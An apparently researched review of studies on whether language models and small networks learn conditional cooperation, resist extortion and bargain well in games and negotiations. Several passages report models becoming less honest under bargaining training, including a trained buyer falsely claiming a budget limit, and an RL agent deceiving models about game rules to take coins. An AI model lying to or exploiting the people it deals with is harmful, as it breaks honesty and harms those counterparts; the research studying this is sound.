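Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that a neural network can learn to identify a partner and adapt to it within a single game. They trained small networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against memory-one players, which respond only to the previous round and whose five probabilities of cooperating were random. The network wasn't told which kind of partner it faced, so it had to infer this from the partner's moves.

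The researchers tried two training methods. One was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other began, as language models do, by training the network on prediction, in this case of moves and rewards in 200,000 games between random memory-one players. The network then favoured moves it predicted would earn more over the next 15 rounds, played new games, and retrained on the results. With both methods, the learning networks ended up cooperating with each other.

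The networks ended up in mutual defection instead when the researchers either gave them information about their partner's identity at the start or trained them only against each other, without the random players. In both cases, training gave the networks little incentive to learn how to identify a partner during the game.

Weis and colleagues then examined how the cooperation arises. A network trained only against random players learned to find the most profitable reply to each partner within a game, which they call an in-context best response. They froze this network's weights and trained a new network against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one, getting it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two extorting networks trained against each other, each made the other more cooperative. With the standard algorithm, some of these pairs later went back to defecting against each other.

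These results support the reply's claim that a learner can adapt in context, but the networks learned to do so from varied partners and reward, not from cooperative demonstrations. The games used for the prediction stage also differed greatly from polite text, because random memory-one players defect in half of their moves on average. Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to large language models, which already learn in context and train on diverse data, but they tested it only on small networks in one game.

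### When the most profitable reply is to give in

The frozen network was easy to extort because it was good at finding the most profitable reply. An extortionate strategy, a type that Press and Dyson described in 2012, makes cooperation the partner's best reply while keeping most of the gain for itself. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

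| After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11/13 | 1/2 | 7/26 | 0 |

In the long run, a partner who always cooperates with the extortionist earns about 1.9 points per round, while the extortionist earns about 3.7. If the partner always defects, both earn 1. No reply earns the partner more than constant cooperation, so a model that correctly calculates its most profitable reply will behave like an unconditional cooperator.

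A tit-for-tat player ends up in mutual defection with the extortionist. The tit-for-tat player then earns 0.9 points less per round than it would by giving in, but the extortionist earns 2.7 points less. Refusing may therefore be worthwhile if the extortionist can learn from it and offer better terms.

A model that calculates the most profitable reply will also exploit anyone who always cooperates. Weis and colleagues' networks often defected against random players that did not behave like tit-for-tat. To cooperate conditionally, a model needs either some concern for fairness or an expectation that its partner will respond to its behavior.

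### Noticing a change and inferring its cause

When the prompt lists every move, a model can notice a defection by reading. Most of the models that Pal and colleagues tested retaliated immediately. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) tested longer games by running language models against 240 classical strategies in a tournament like Axelrod's. Games lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models did as well as the best classical strategies, and sometimes better. They typically opened with cooperation, retaliated against defection and were willing to forgive. However, the prompt named the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so the models could have drawn on what they had read about it.

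The researchers also had opponents switch strategies in the middle of a game. The paper's introduction states that the models adapted more slowly than people, but in the results table the best model took an average of 3.7 rounds to adapt and people took 5.4. Only ten people took part, so the comparison would be weak even if the paper were consistent.

The measure of adaptation is also hard to interpret, because it counts the rounds until play "recovers" after the switch. When a cooperative opponent started defecting, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly rose again. If the opponent was still defecting, returning to cooperation was a mistake, no matter how quickly the models did it.

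Noticing exploitation is harder when the partner lies about the situation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a game in which two players divide ten coins, and their rock-paper-scissors hands determine who values the coins more. An agent trained by reinforcement learning tried to claim the coins by misrepresenting which hand beats which. In the paper's sample games, GPT-5 Nano and GPT-OSS 120B accepted both the false claim and the proposed split, though the samples don't show how often this happens. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in Affonso's games, so even an uncooperative model can be easy to deceive.

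To respond well, a model must also work out what a defection means. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that most of the reasons models gave for their moves in prisoner's dilemma tournaments referred to the opponent's behaviour or strategy. The two language models that classified these reasons disagreed about what counted as such a reference. One of them, Gemini, required an explicit hypothesis, such as that the opponent was playing tit-for-tat.

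A model may also have worked out more than it writes. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple classifiers to read hidden facts about a game, such as the opponent's strategy, from the internal activity of three open-weight models. In four of five comparisons, these readings were more accurate than the models' own answers. But the internal estimates gave too much weight to the first and most recent rounds, and they drifted further from Bayes' rule as games went on. An exploiter might therefore get away with behaving badly in the middle of a game by behaving well at the start and just before asking for something.

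Showing a model more history can also change how much it cooperates. In one set of prisoner's dilemmas in *The Memory Curse* (2026), models answered without reasoning first. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when shown one past round and 25% when shown 80. Gemma 3 12B and two Llama models cooperated almost 100% of the time regardless of how much history they were shown.

### Knowing the right answer without acting on it

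*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared what models said about a game with how they played it. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, so reaching the target is better for the group only when p is above one half.

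The researchers asked the models, in separate questions, whether contributing an equal share or contributing nothing would earn more on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk. But their contributions stayed at about 20 units whether the risk was low or high.

Strong risk aversion could explain why a model contributes even when a catastrophe is unlikely, but not why four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero. The table shows the average number of units each model contributed per game. In all four situations, contributing nothing would have earned the model the most.

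| Model | No risk | No risk, told that only its own payoff matters | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

The original prompt left out the player's goal, which was part of the problem. When the researchers added one, Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted sensibly to the level of risk, contributing 7.7 units when the risk was 10% and 20.1 when it was 90%.

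The models responded more to their partners than to the risk, but not always by reciprocating. Claude gave about half as much to partners who gave nothing as to those who gave the maximum. Qwen gave more to partners who gave nothing than to generous ones, and kept contributing after the group could no longer reach the target. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna also gave less to generous partners, but this was reasonable because those partners reached the target by themselves after six rounds. Qwen and Grok ran without reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about what reasoning can achieve.

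Models that do reason can also fail to use what they know. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-235B agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery time and warranty. In some negotiations, an agent's prompt included a ranked summary of what the other side cared about. A good negotiator could use this summary to trade concessions that mattered little to it for terms it valued highly.

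The table shows how well each side did, on a scale where 0 is the point at which that side would walk away and 1 is its ideal deal.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 |

Giving the seller this information helped the buyer. The seller's own score fell, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. The agents' written reasoning showed that they had understood the information. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers were right about more than 70% of the seller's priorities they had mentioned. This partly tests reading, since the prompt had told them those priorities, but uninformed agents also did better than chance.

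The agents had trouble turning this knowledge into good offers. When they conceded something the other side wanted, they usually got nothing they prioritized in return. Sellers in particular tended to use what they knew to accommodate the buyer. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to state what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer. This did not make the agreements more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, though the increase could be due to chance.

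Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap in simpler games. The models would have earned higher payoffs in about 95% of games if they had acted optimally on the estimates in their internal activity. Adding those estimates to the prompt did not consistently help. In the repeated matrix games, though, the models had to reply with a single letter, and they might have done better if they had been able to reason first.

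Few other studies have tested this step. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026) notes that earlier work offers limited evidence on whether representing an adaptive opponent changes an agent's strategy.

### Whether reasoning makes models selective or just less cooperative

If models can reason out when to withhold cooperation, reasoning should make them cooperate less with exploiters while still cooperating with cooperative partners. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) instead found a general decline in cooperation. In a public goods game played once, GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning. The paper then compared models from four developers with and without reasoning, using 100 trials for each game. The table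 gives the cooperation rates.

| Models (without reasoning / with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma, without | Prisoner's dilemma, with | Public goods game, without | Public goods game, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |

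In another game, a model had given points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it could then give up a small amount to take points from that partner. In all four families, the reasoning models punished the partner less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. The rate fell from 13% to 4% for OpenAI's models and from 100% to 74% for Google's. But in two other punishment games, the reasoning versions from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished more than their counterparts.

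The one-off cooperation games can't show whether reasoning makes a model selective, because the model has no information about its partner and defecting always earns more. Li and Shirado's ten-round public goods games are more informative. GPT-4o cooperated less over time when its group included o1, while o1 cooperated more when its group included GPT-4o, so both models adjusted to their partners. However, all-o1 groups earned less than a fifth as much as all-GPT-4o groups.

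Newer reasoning models are more selective about when they cooperate. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, the closest follow-up from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. Overall, they cooperated in 52–57% of rounds, compared with 43–57% for three older models without built-in reasoning, so they were not simply less cooperative. Unlike Weis and colleagues' frozen network, they mostly refused to give in to extortion, though giving in would probably have earned them more.

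The newer models were also better at evaluating payoffs. In a "harmony game", where cooperating is the best choice whatever the partner does, they always cooperated. Older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were trying to match their partner's behaviour.

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from reasoning. An extortionate partner defects more often than a generous one, so a model that merely copied its partner's last move would also treat the two differently. The partner's strategy influenced Claude 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about equally, and the same was true of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Only Gemini became much more responsive to it. The newer models also differ from the older ones in size and training, and they still did better in the harmony game when the researchers reduced how much they could reason.

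In the closer comparisons in Affonso's study, extended thinking had almost no effect on cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with extended thinking and 39.8% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with thinking and 28.5% without it. Both differences are far smaller than the drops that Li and Shirado found for OpenAI's and Google's models.

Smaller models may need help to reason about the long term. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters play 30-round games with generous and extortionate partners. Models without explicit reasoning barely distinguished between the two. Reasoning models tended to focus on immediate payoffs, which undermined long-term cooperation. A short reminder to maximise the total payoff across all rounds made several of them more reciprocal. These models could reason their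 way to reciprocity, but only after the prompt specified which consequences to consider.

### Which steps the evidence supports

The strongest evidence is that recent models reliably notice an open defection and act on it when the prompt states the payoffs and records every move, so they do not need demonstrations of refusal for that kind of game. There is some evidence that they can infer a partner's strategy or priorities, but little that they can do so when the partner is deceptive or changes behaviour.

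Newer models are better at evaluation, but this does not settle what a model should aim for, since the most profitable reply can be to submit to an extortionist or to exploit someone generous. Outside simple games, models are weakest at acting on a correct conclusion, as the car negotiations show. A model that has learned from demonstrations to be accommodating may therefore remain so even when it understands what the other side is doing.

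## Whether training with exploitative partners supplies what imitation lacks

If models fail to withhold cooperation because their data lack exploitation episodes, supplying those episodes should help. The training works if the model stops cooperating with exploiters but still cooperates with everyone else, which some experiments have achieved in small games. But meeting exploiters is not enough by itself, because agents that train only for their own reward, alongside other selfish learners, often end up defecting against everyone.

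### Written episodes and direct experience

Developers could add written exploitation episodes to the demonstrations, so that the model learns to predict what people did after someone cheated them, or they could let the model interact with exploiters and train it on the payoffs. A written episode shows only one response and its result, not what would have happened if the person had responded differently. A model that interacts can refuse one partner and give in to a similar one, and training can use the difference in rewards. Interaction also exposes the model to situations that its own mistakes create.

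No one seems to have run a controlled comparison of imitation and training with exploitative partners using the same episodes. A fair test would record every game that one copy of a model plays while learning from rewards, train a second copy to imitate those records, and then match both with new exploiters. Samiei and colleagues ran a similar test in which people learned about a machine, and those who only watched did worse than those who experimented.

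The closest evidence comes from negotiation. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), neural networks learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided books, hats and balls. The networks wrote fluently but were "overly willing to compromise". They became considerably better negotiators after practising against copies of themselves to score points. But this practice changed both the training method and the dialogues they learned from, so the improvement could have come from either.

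Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, trace the problem to the human dialogues used as training data. Nearly 80% of them end in agreement, so an imitator learns to agree almost regardless of the terms. In one example, it accepted a deal worth 0 points out of 10 while its partner got 8. An agent trained to score points against this imitator learned to make demands without conceding anything, because the imitator kept accepting. When the agent negotiated with people, they were less patient and often walked away.

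The researchers then varied the training partner while keeping the same selfish reward. About 100 people negotiated with each finished agent.

| Training partner | Agent's average points | Person's average points | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of human dialogues | 5.6 | 4.7 | 19.8% |
| Agent trained to be fair | 5.2 | 4.6 | 24.4% |
| Agent trained to be selfish | 5.9 | 6.2 | 9.7% |

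The differences in the agents' own points could be due to chance, but the differences in failed negotiations probably aren't. An uncompromising partner taught the agent to make concessions, since both sides earned nothing without a deal. The experiment shows that a partner's resistance can teach restraint, but it does not test whether the agent can resist exploitation. Chawla and colleagues also tried to teach an agent when to concede by training it with a variety of partners, but the training was unstable.

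Written examples and interaction may work best together. Hua and colleagues needed both for Craigslist bargaining. They also found that examples with written reasoning about the other side worked better than examples of moves alone.

### Making partners unpredictable

Baker trained small neural networks on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, randomly varying how much weight the players gave to each other's rewards in each game. The networks therefore played with both friendly and selfish partners, but Baker didn't add any fixed exploiters.

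In this version of the game, cooperating always costs a player 2 points and gives the partner 4. If a player puts weight w on the partner's reward and 1 − w on its own, cooperating pays off within a single round when:

4w > 2(1 − w), or w > 1/3

Each player saw only a noisy reading of these weights, and some players had better information than others. A player unsure whether its partner was friendly had to watch what the partner did. For the final test, Baker removed the reward sharing and the noise, which left an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

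Networks trained only for their own reward learned to defect. Those trained with random, uncertain reward sharing learned to cooperate with each other. In ten-round tests, these networks also defected more against a partner who always defected than against one who always cooperated. They learned this conditional cooperation without demonstrations.

Whether training with exploitative partners taught agents when to withhold cooperation depended on the details of the training. Reciprocity never emerged when teammates shared rewards equally and everyone knew the exact reward-sharing weights. A player could then decide whether to cooperate from the weights alone, without watching its partner. Weis and colleagues saw a similar failure when they told each network which partner it faced.

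Baker's networks also ended up defecting when both players received identical noisy readings. When the readings differed but were equally reliable, the networks cooperated with each other, but they often kept cooperating with a player that always defected. Unconditional cooperation can therefore come from reinforcement learning as well as from imitation.

Playing against older versions of themselves 10% of the time made the networks' reciprocity much more stable. In a three-player version, networks could also learn from watching others. They usually defected when they first met a partner they had seen defect against someone else. They were less reliable at telling a familiar cooperator from a known defector, and learned to do so only when they trained more often with older versions.

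One of Baker's measures is easy to satisfy. It counts a network as reciprocal if the network defects just once more in ten rounds against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator, so a player with a reciprocity gap of about 0.1 could pass.

### Training language models to reciprocate

Language models start with far more knowledge of human behaviour than Baker's networks, but this did not prevent the same collapse into defection. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* reports that versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma became greedy in the prisoner's dilemma and in two games about dividing items when they trained against themselves for their own reward.

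The researchers then used a method called Advantage Alignment. A move's advantage is how much better it turns out than the average alternative. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens moves with a high advantage for the player. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

credit for a move = own advantage + β × partner's advantage × own recent advantages

The last factor is a sum that weights recent rounds more heavily, and β sets the strength of the whole term. The term strengthens moves that help the partner if the player has recently done well, and moves that hurt the partner if the player has done badly. The model needs the partner's rewards during training but not afterwards.

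The model also played about half its training games against older versions of itself. When the researchers kept these older partners but set β to zero, every run became greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, two of these greedy models each earned 1 point per round, the payoff for mutual defection, compared with 2.96 out of 3 under the full method. Training with varied partners was therefore not enough to keep these models from becoming greedy. The added term already contains a form of reciprocity, so the experiment does not show that models will discover reciprocity from exploitation alone.

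The table shows average points per round in the two harder games. In the item game, both players can see how much each item is worth to the other, but in the coin game from the previous section they have to find this out by talking. The "reciprocator" is Qwen-2.5-7B trained with Advantage Alignment.

| First player / second player | Item game: first | Item game: second | Coin game: first | Coin game: second |
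|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator / reciprocator | 109.8 | 109.8 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocator / cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Reciprocator / defector | 82.0 | 86.5 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Cooperator / defector | 68.3 | 141.7 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Defector / defector | 82.5 | 82.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

In the item game, a defector earned 141.7 points against the unconditional cooperator but only 86.5 against the reciprocator, less than reciprocators earned when playing each other. In one example from the coin game, the reciprocator punished a greedy partner, then resumed cooperating once the partner did.

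But the reciprocator also took advantage of the unconditional cooperator. Failed training explains part of this, since two of the eight runs in each of these games ended in greedy play. Even if those two behaved like pure defectors in the item game, the other six would have averaged about 131 points against the cooperator's 114. The training taught the model to withhold cooperation from exploiters, but not to treat every cooperative partner fairly.

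The researchers also tested whether a selfish learner could learn to exploit the finished reciprocator. Against a fixed GPT-OSS-120B running with low reasoning effort, the learner began to exploit the model after about 50 training steps. Against the fixed reciprocator, it learned to cooperate, as learners did with Lerer and Peysakhovich's reciprocating teacher.

### Learning to resist pressure in bargaining

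Exploitative partners often use pressure rather than open defection. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to buy products from another copy of the same model. The reward came directly from the price, so training needed no human or AI ratings:

reward = (buyer's budget − price) / |buyer's budget − seller's cost|

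For profitable deals, this is the same 0-to-1 scale that Microsoft Research used in its marketplace task. The buyer scored 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget. Some products cost the seller more than the buyer could spend, so the buyer also had to learn when to refuse a deal.

Early in training, the buyer learned to make very low offers, and many negotiations ended in deadlock. It then raised its opening offers a little, and later learned to open low and bargain the price down. For one product with a budget of $56, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and went up to $56 on its next turn, while the trained buyer opened at $10 and paid $30.

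After training the buyer, the researchers tested it with sellers instructed to beg, to insult, or to refuse nearly every offer. The table gives average rewards.

| Seller | Before training | After training | GPT-5.4 with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.013 | 0.766 | 0.402 |
| Begging | −0.017 | 0.695 | 0.380 |
| Insulting | −0.158 | 0.499 | 0.126 |
| Unyielding | −0.369 | 0.117 | −0.001 |

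The trained buyer did better against every seller, so training greatly reduced the problem of conceding under pressure. But it did not produce conditional cooperation. In completed deals, the buyer took 84% of the available gain from neutral sellers, who had not pressured it, compared with 70% from begging sellers, 50% from insulting ones and 13% from unyielding ones. As with SocialRL, nothing in the reward encouraged the buyer to treat fair sellers better.

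### What the training costs

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) examined whether training a model to bargain for profit makes it deceive more often. They trained Qwen3-8B to bargain over everyday products such as rice and soap, using two reinforcement learning algorithms. The reward was the model's share of the gap between the two sides' reservation prices. GPT-5.2 rated honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for being fully helpful even against one's own interest. In one negotiation, the trained buyer told the seller that it could not go above $30, although its budget was $56.

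Training the buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the gap and the buyer's honesty by 0.35 points. Training the seller raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the algorithm, and lowered the seller's honesty by up to 0.72 points. With one algorithm, the average price exceeded the most the untrained buyer should have paid, so the buyer lost money by trading. Honesty fell even though nothing in the reward specifically favoured lying.

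Training made the models harder, more exploitative bargainers, but no better at spotting deception. When neither side knew the other's reservation price, trained buyers became slightly more credulous, by 0.11 points on a similar scale.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single model to play both roles against itself. It made fewer deals than the original model, and prices shifted in the seller's favour. The two sides' combined gain fell by up to 14% of the available gap.

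These negotiations were one-off, so a buyer could not punish a dishonest seller by refusing to trade again. Repeated dealings might make honesty more profitable. The experiment also trained only one small model, with reasoning disabled. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and three other models without this training weren't especially honest either, scoring only 1.0 to 1.3 when they knew both reservation prices and the other side did not.

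### Whether the lessons transfer

Liu and colleagues' buyer kept much of its skill against an unfamiliar, stronger seller, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. Its average reward was 0.408, compared with −0.274 before training and 0.182 when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. The published figures are not fully consistent, because a buyer that completed 75% of deals and took 40.8% of the gain in each would average about 0.31, though that would still be the highest. The result is good evidence that the skill transfers to new partners, but the task and offer format were the same as in training.

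Transfer to new games is less reliable, as Hua and colleagues' mixed results showed. When they trained one model on their six games in turn, its final average was 0.627 with a carefully chosen order and 0.562 with an order designed to interfere with transfer.

*MoralReason* (2025) raises a similar doubt about two earlier attempts to teach models moral behaviour in games. One used reinforcement learning and the other used supervised examples, but both stayed within particular game settings. The reinforcement-learning study tested the model on games that closely resembled the training games, which makes it hard to show that the model had learned a general principle.

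Recognising partners with hidden aims is a broader skill that might transfer. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes agents trained on games such as Avalon, in which some players conceal their side. The trained agents were particularly good at working out hidden roles from discussion and at predicting other players' decisions. They learned to influence others when the reward explicitly covered doing so. However, everyone in these games knows that some players are hiding something, whereas an assistant usually has no such warning.

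Transfer can also fail because exploiters are much more common in training than in use. Suppose exploiters defect 90% of the time, while honest partners appear to defect 5% of the time by mistake. If half of the training partners are exploiters, a partner who defects once has a 95% chance of being one. If only 2% of an assistant's real customers are exploiters, the chance is 27%. If the model learned in training to stop cooperating after one defection, most of the customers it stopped cooperating with would be honest.

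Training through interaction also takes far more experience than real customers could provide. In Baker's most complex game, where three agents compete for food that can support only two, 1,000 training iterations took about 3.8 million episodes. Developers therefore need simulated exploiters, which may behave differently from real ones. None of these studies tested whether a model trained in games would notice exploitation such as a friendly customer repeatedly inventing reasons for a refund.

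### Stating the rule or learning it

Developers could also instruct a model to help people but stop helping anyone who exploits it. This takes almost no effort, and people can read and revise the rule. It also avoids rewarding the model for bargaining hard. Pal and colleagues removed some models' retaliation with one sentence, so a different sentence might restore it.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* tests this directly by telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and defining cooperation and defection for each game. The instructions worked fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the item and coin games, where Advantage Alignment usually did. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might follow the instructions better.

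The instructions for the coin game also show how hard it is to define exploitation. They described defecting as lying about one's hand and claiming all ten coins, but the greedy agents often told the truth about their hands and then claimed every coin. Read literally, the rule covers neither this behaviour nor how to respond to it. The researchers do not say whether this gap caused the failure, and the model also struggled in the item game, where lying was impossible.

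Exploitation is even harder to define outside games. A rule that stops refunds after the third request would cut off unlucky customers along with dishonest ones, and a dishonest customer who knew the rule could stay within the limit. A vaguer rule against "taking advantage" leaves the model to decide what that means, which its training may not have taught it to do. Rules that require good behaviour without setting limits on it can even make a model easier to exploit. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier findings that ethical constraints can make models more cooperative but also more vulnerable to selfish agents.

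Learned behaviour can respond to cases that nobody wrote down, but it depends on the reward and the training partners. It can also go wrong in ways that are hard to predict. Some Advantage Alignment runs became greedy, and all three runs using the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down. Baker warns that letting agents learn when to defect may create additional safety problems, because it is harder to guarantee that they will choose correctly.

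A compromise is to specify when the agent should switch between cooperating and defecting, but let it learn how to do each. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns a strategy for each, predicts how its partner will respond to its moves, and uses a fixed rule to switch strategies. In small two-player games, one such agent led ordinary selfish learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected.

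The agent sees only its own rewards, so it estimates its partner's interests by imagining itself in the partner's place. This works only if both sides have the same actions and similar incentives, unlike a shopkeeper and a customer. Morri and colleagues also limited their games to two players, so that the agent always knew whom to punish for a defection.

A stated rule may help an assistant most by limiting the damage from its mistakes. Interaction could teach the model to recognise suspicious patterns, while a rule forbids it to lie and requires it to ask for evidence or refer the case to a person before refusing. A customer whom the model wrongly suspected would then face a delay instead of losing a refund.
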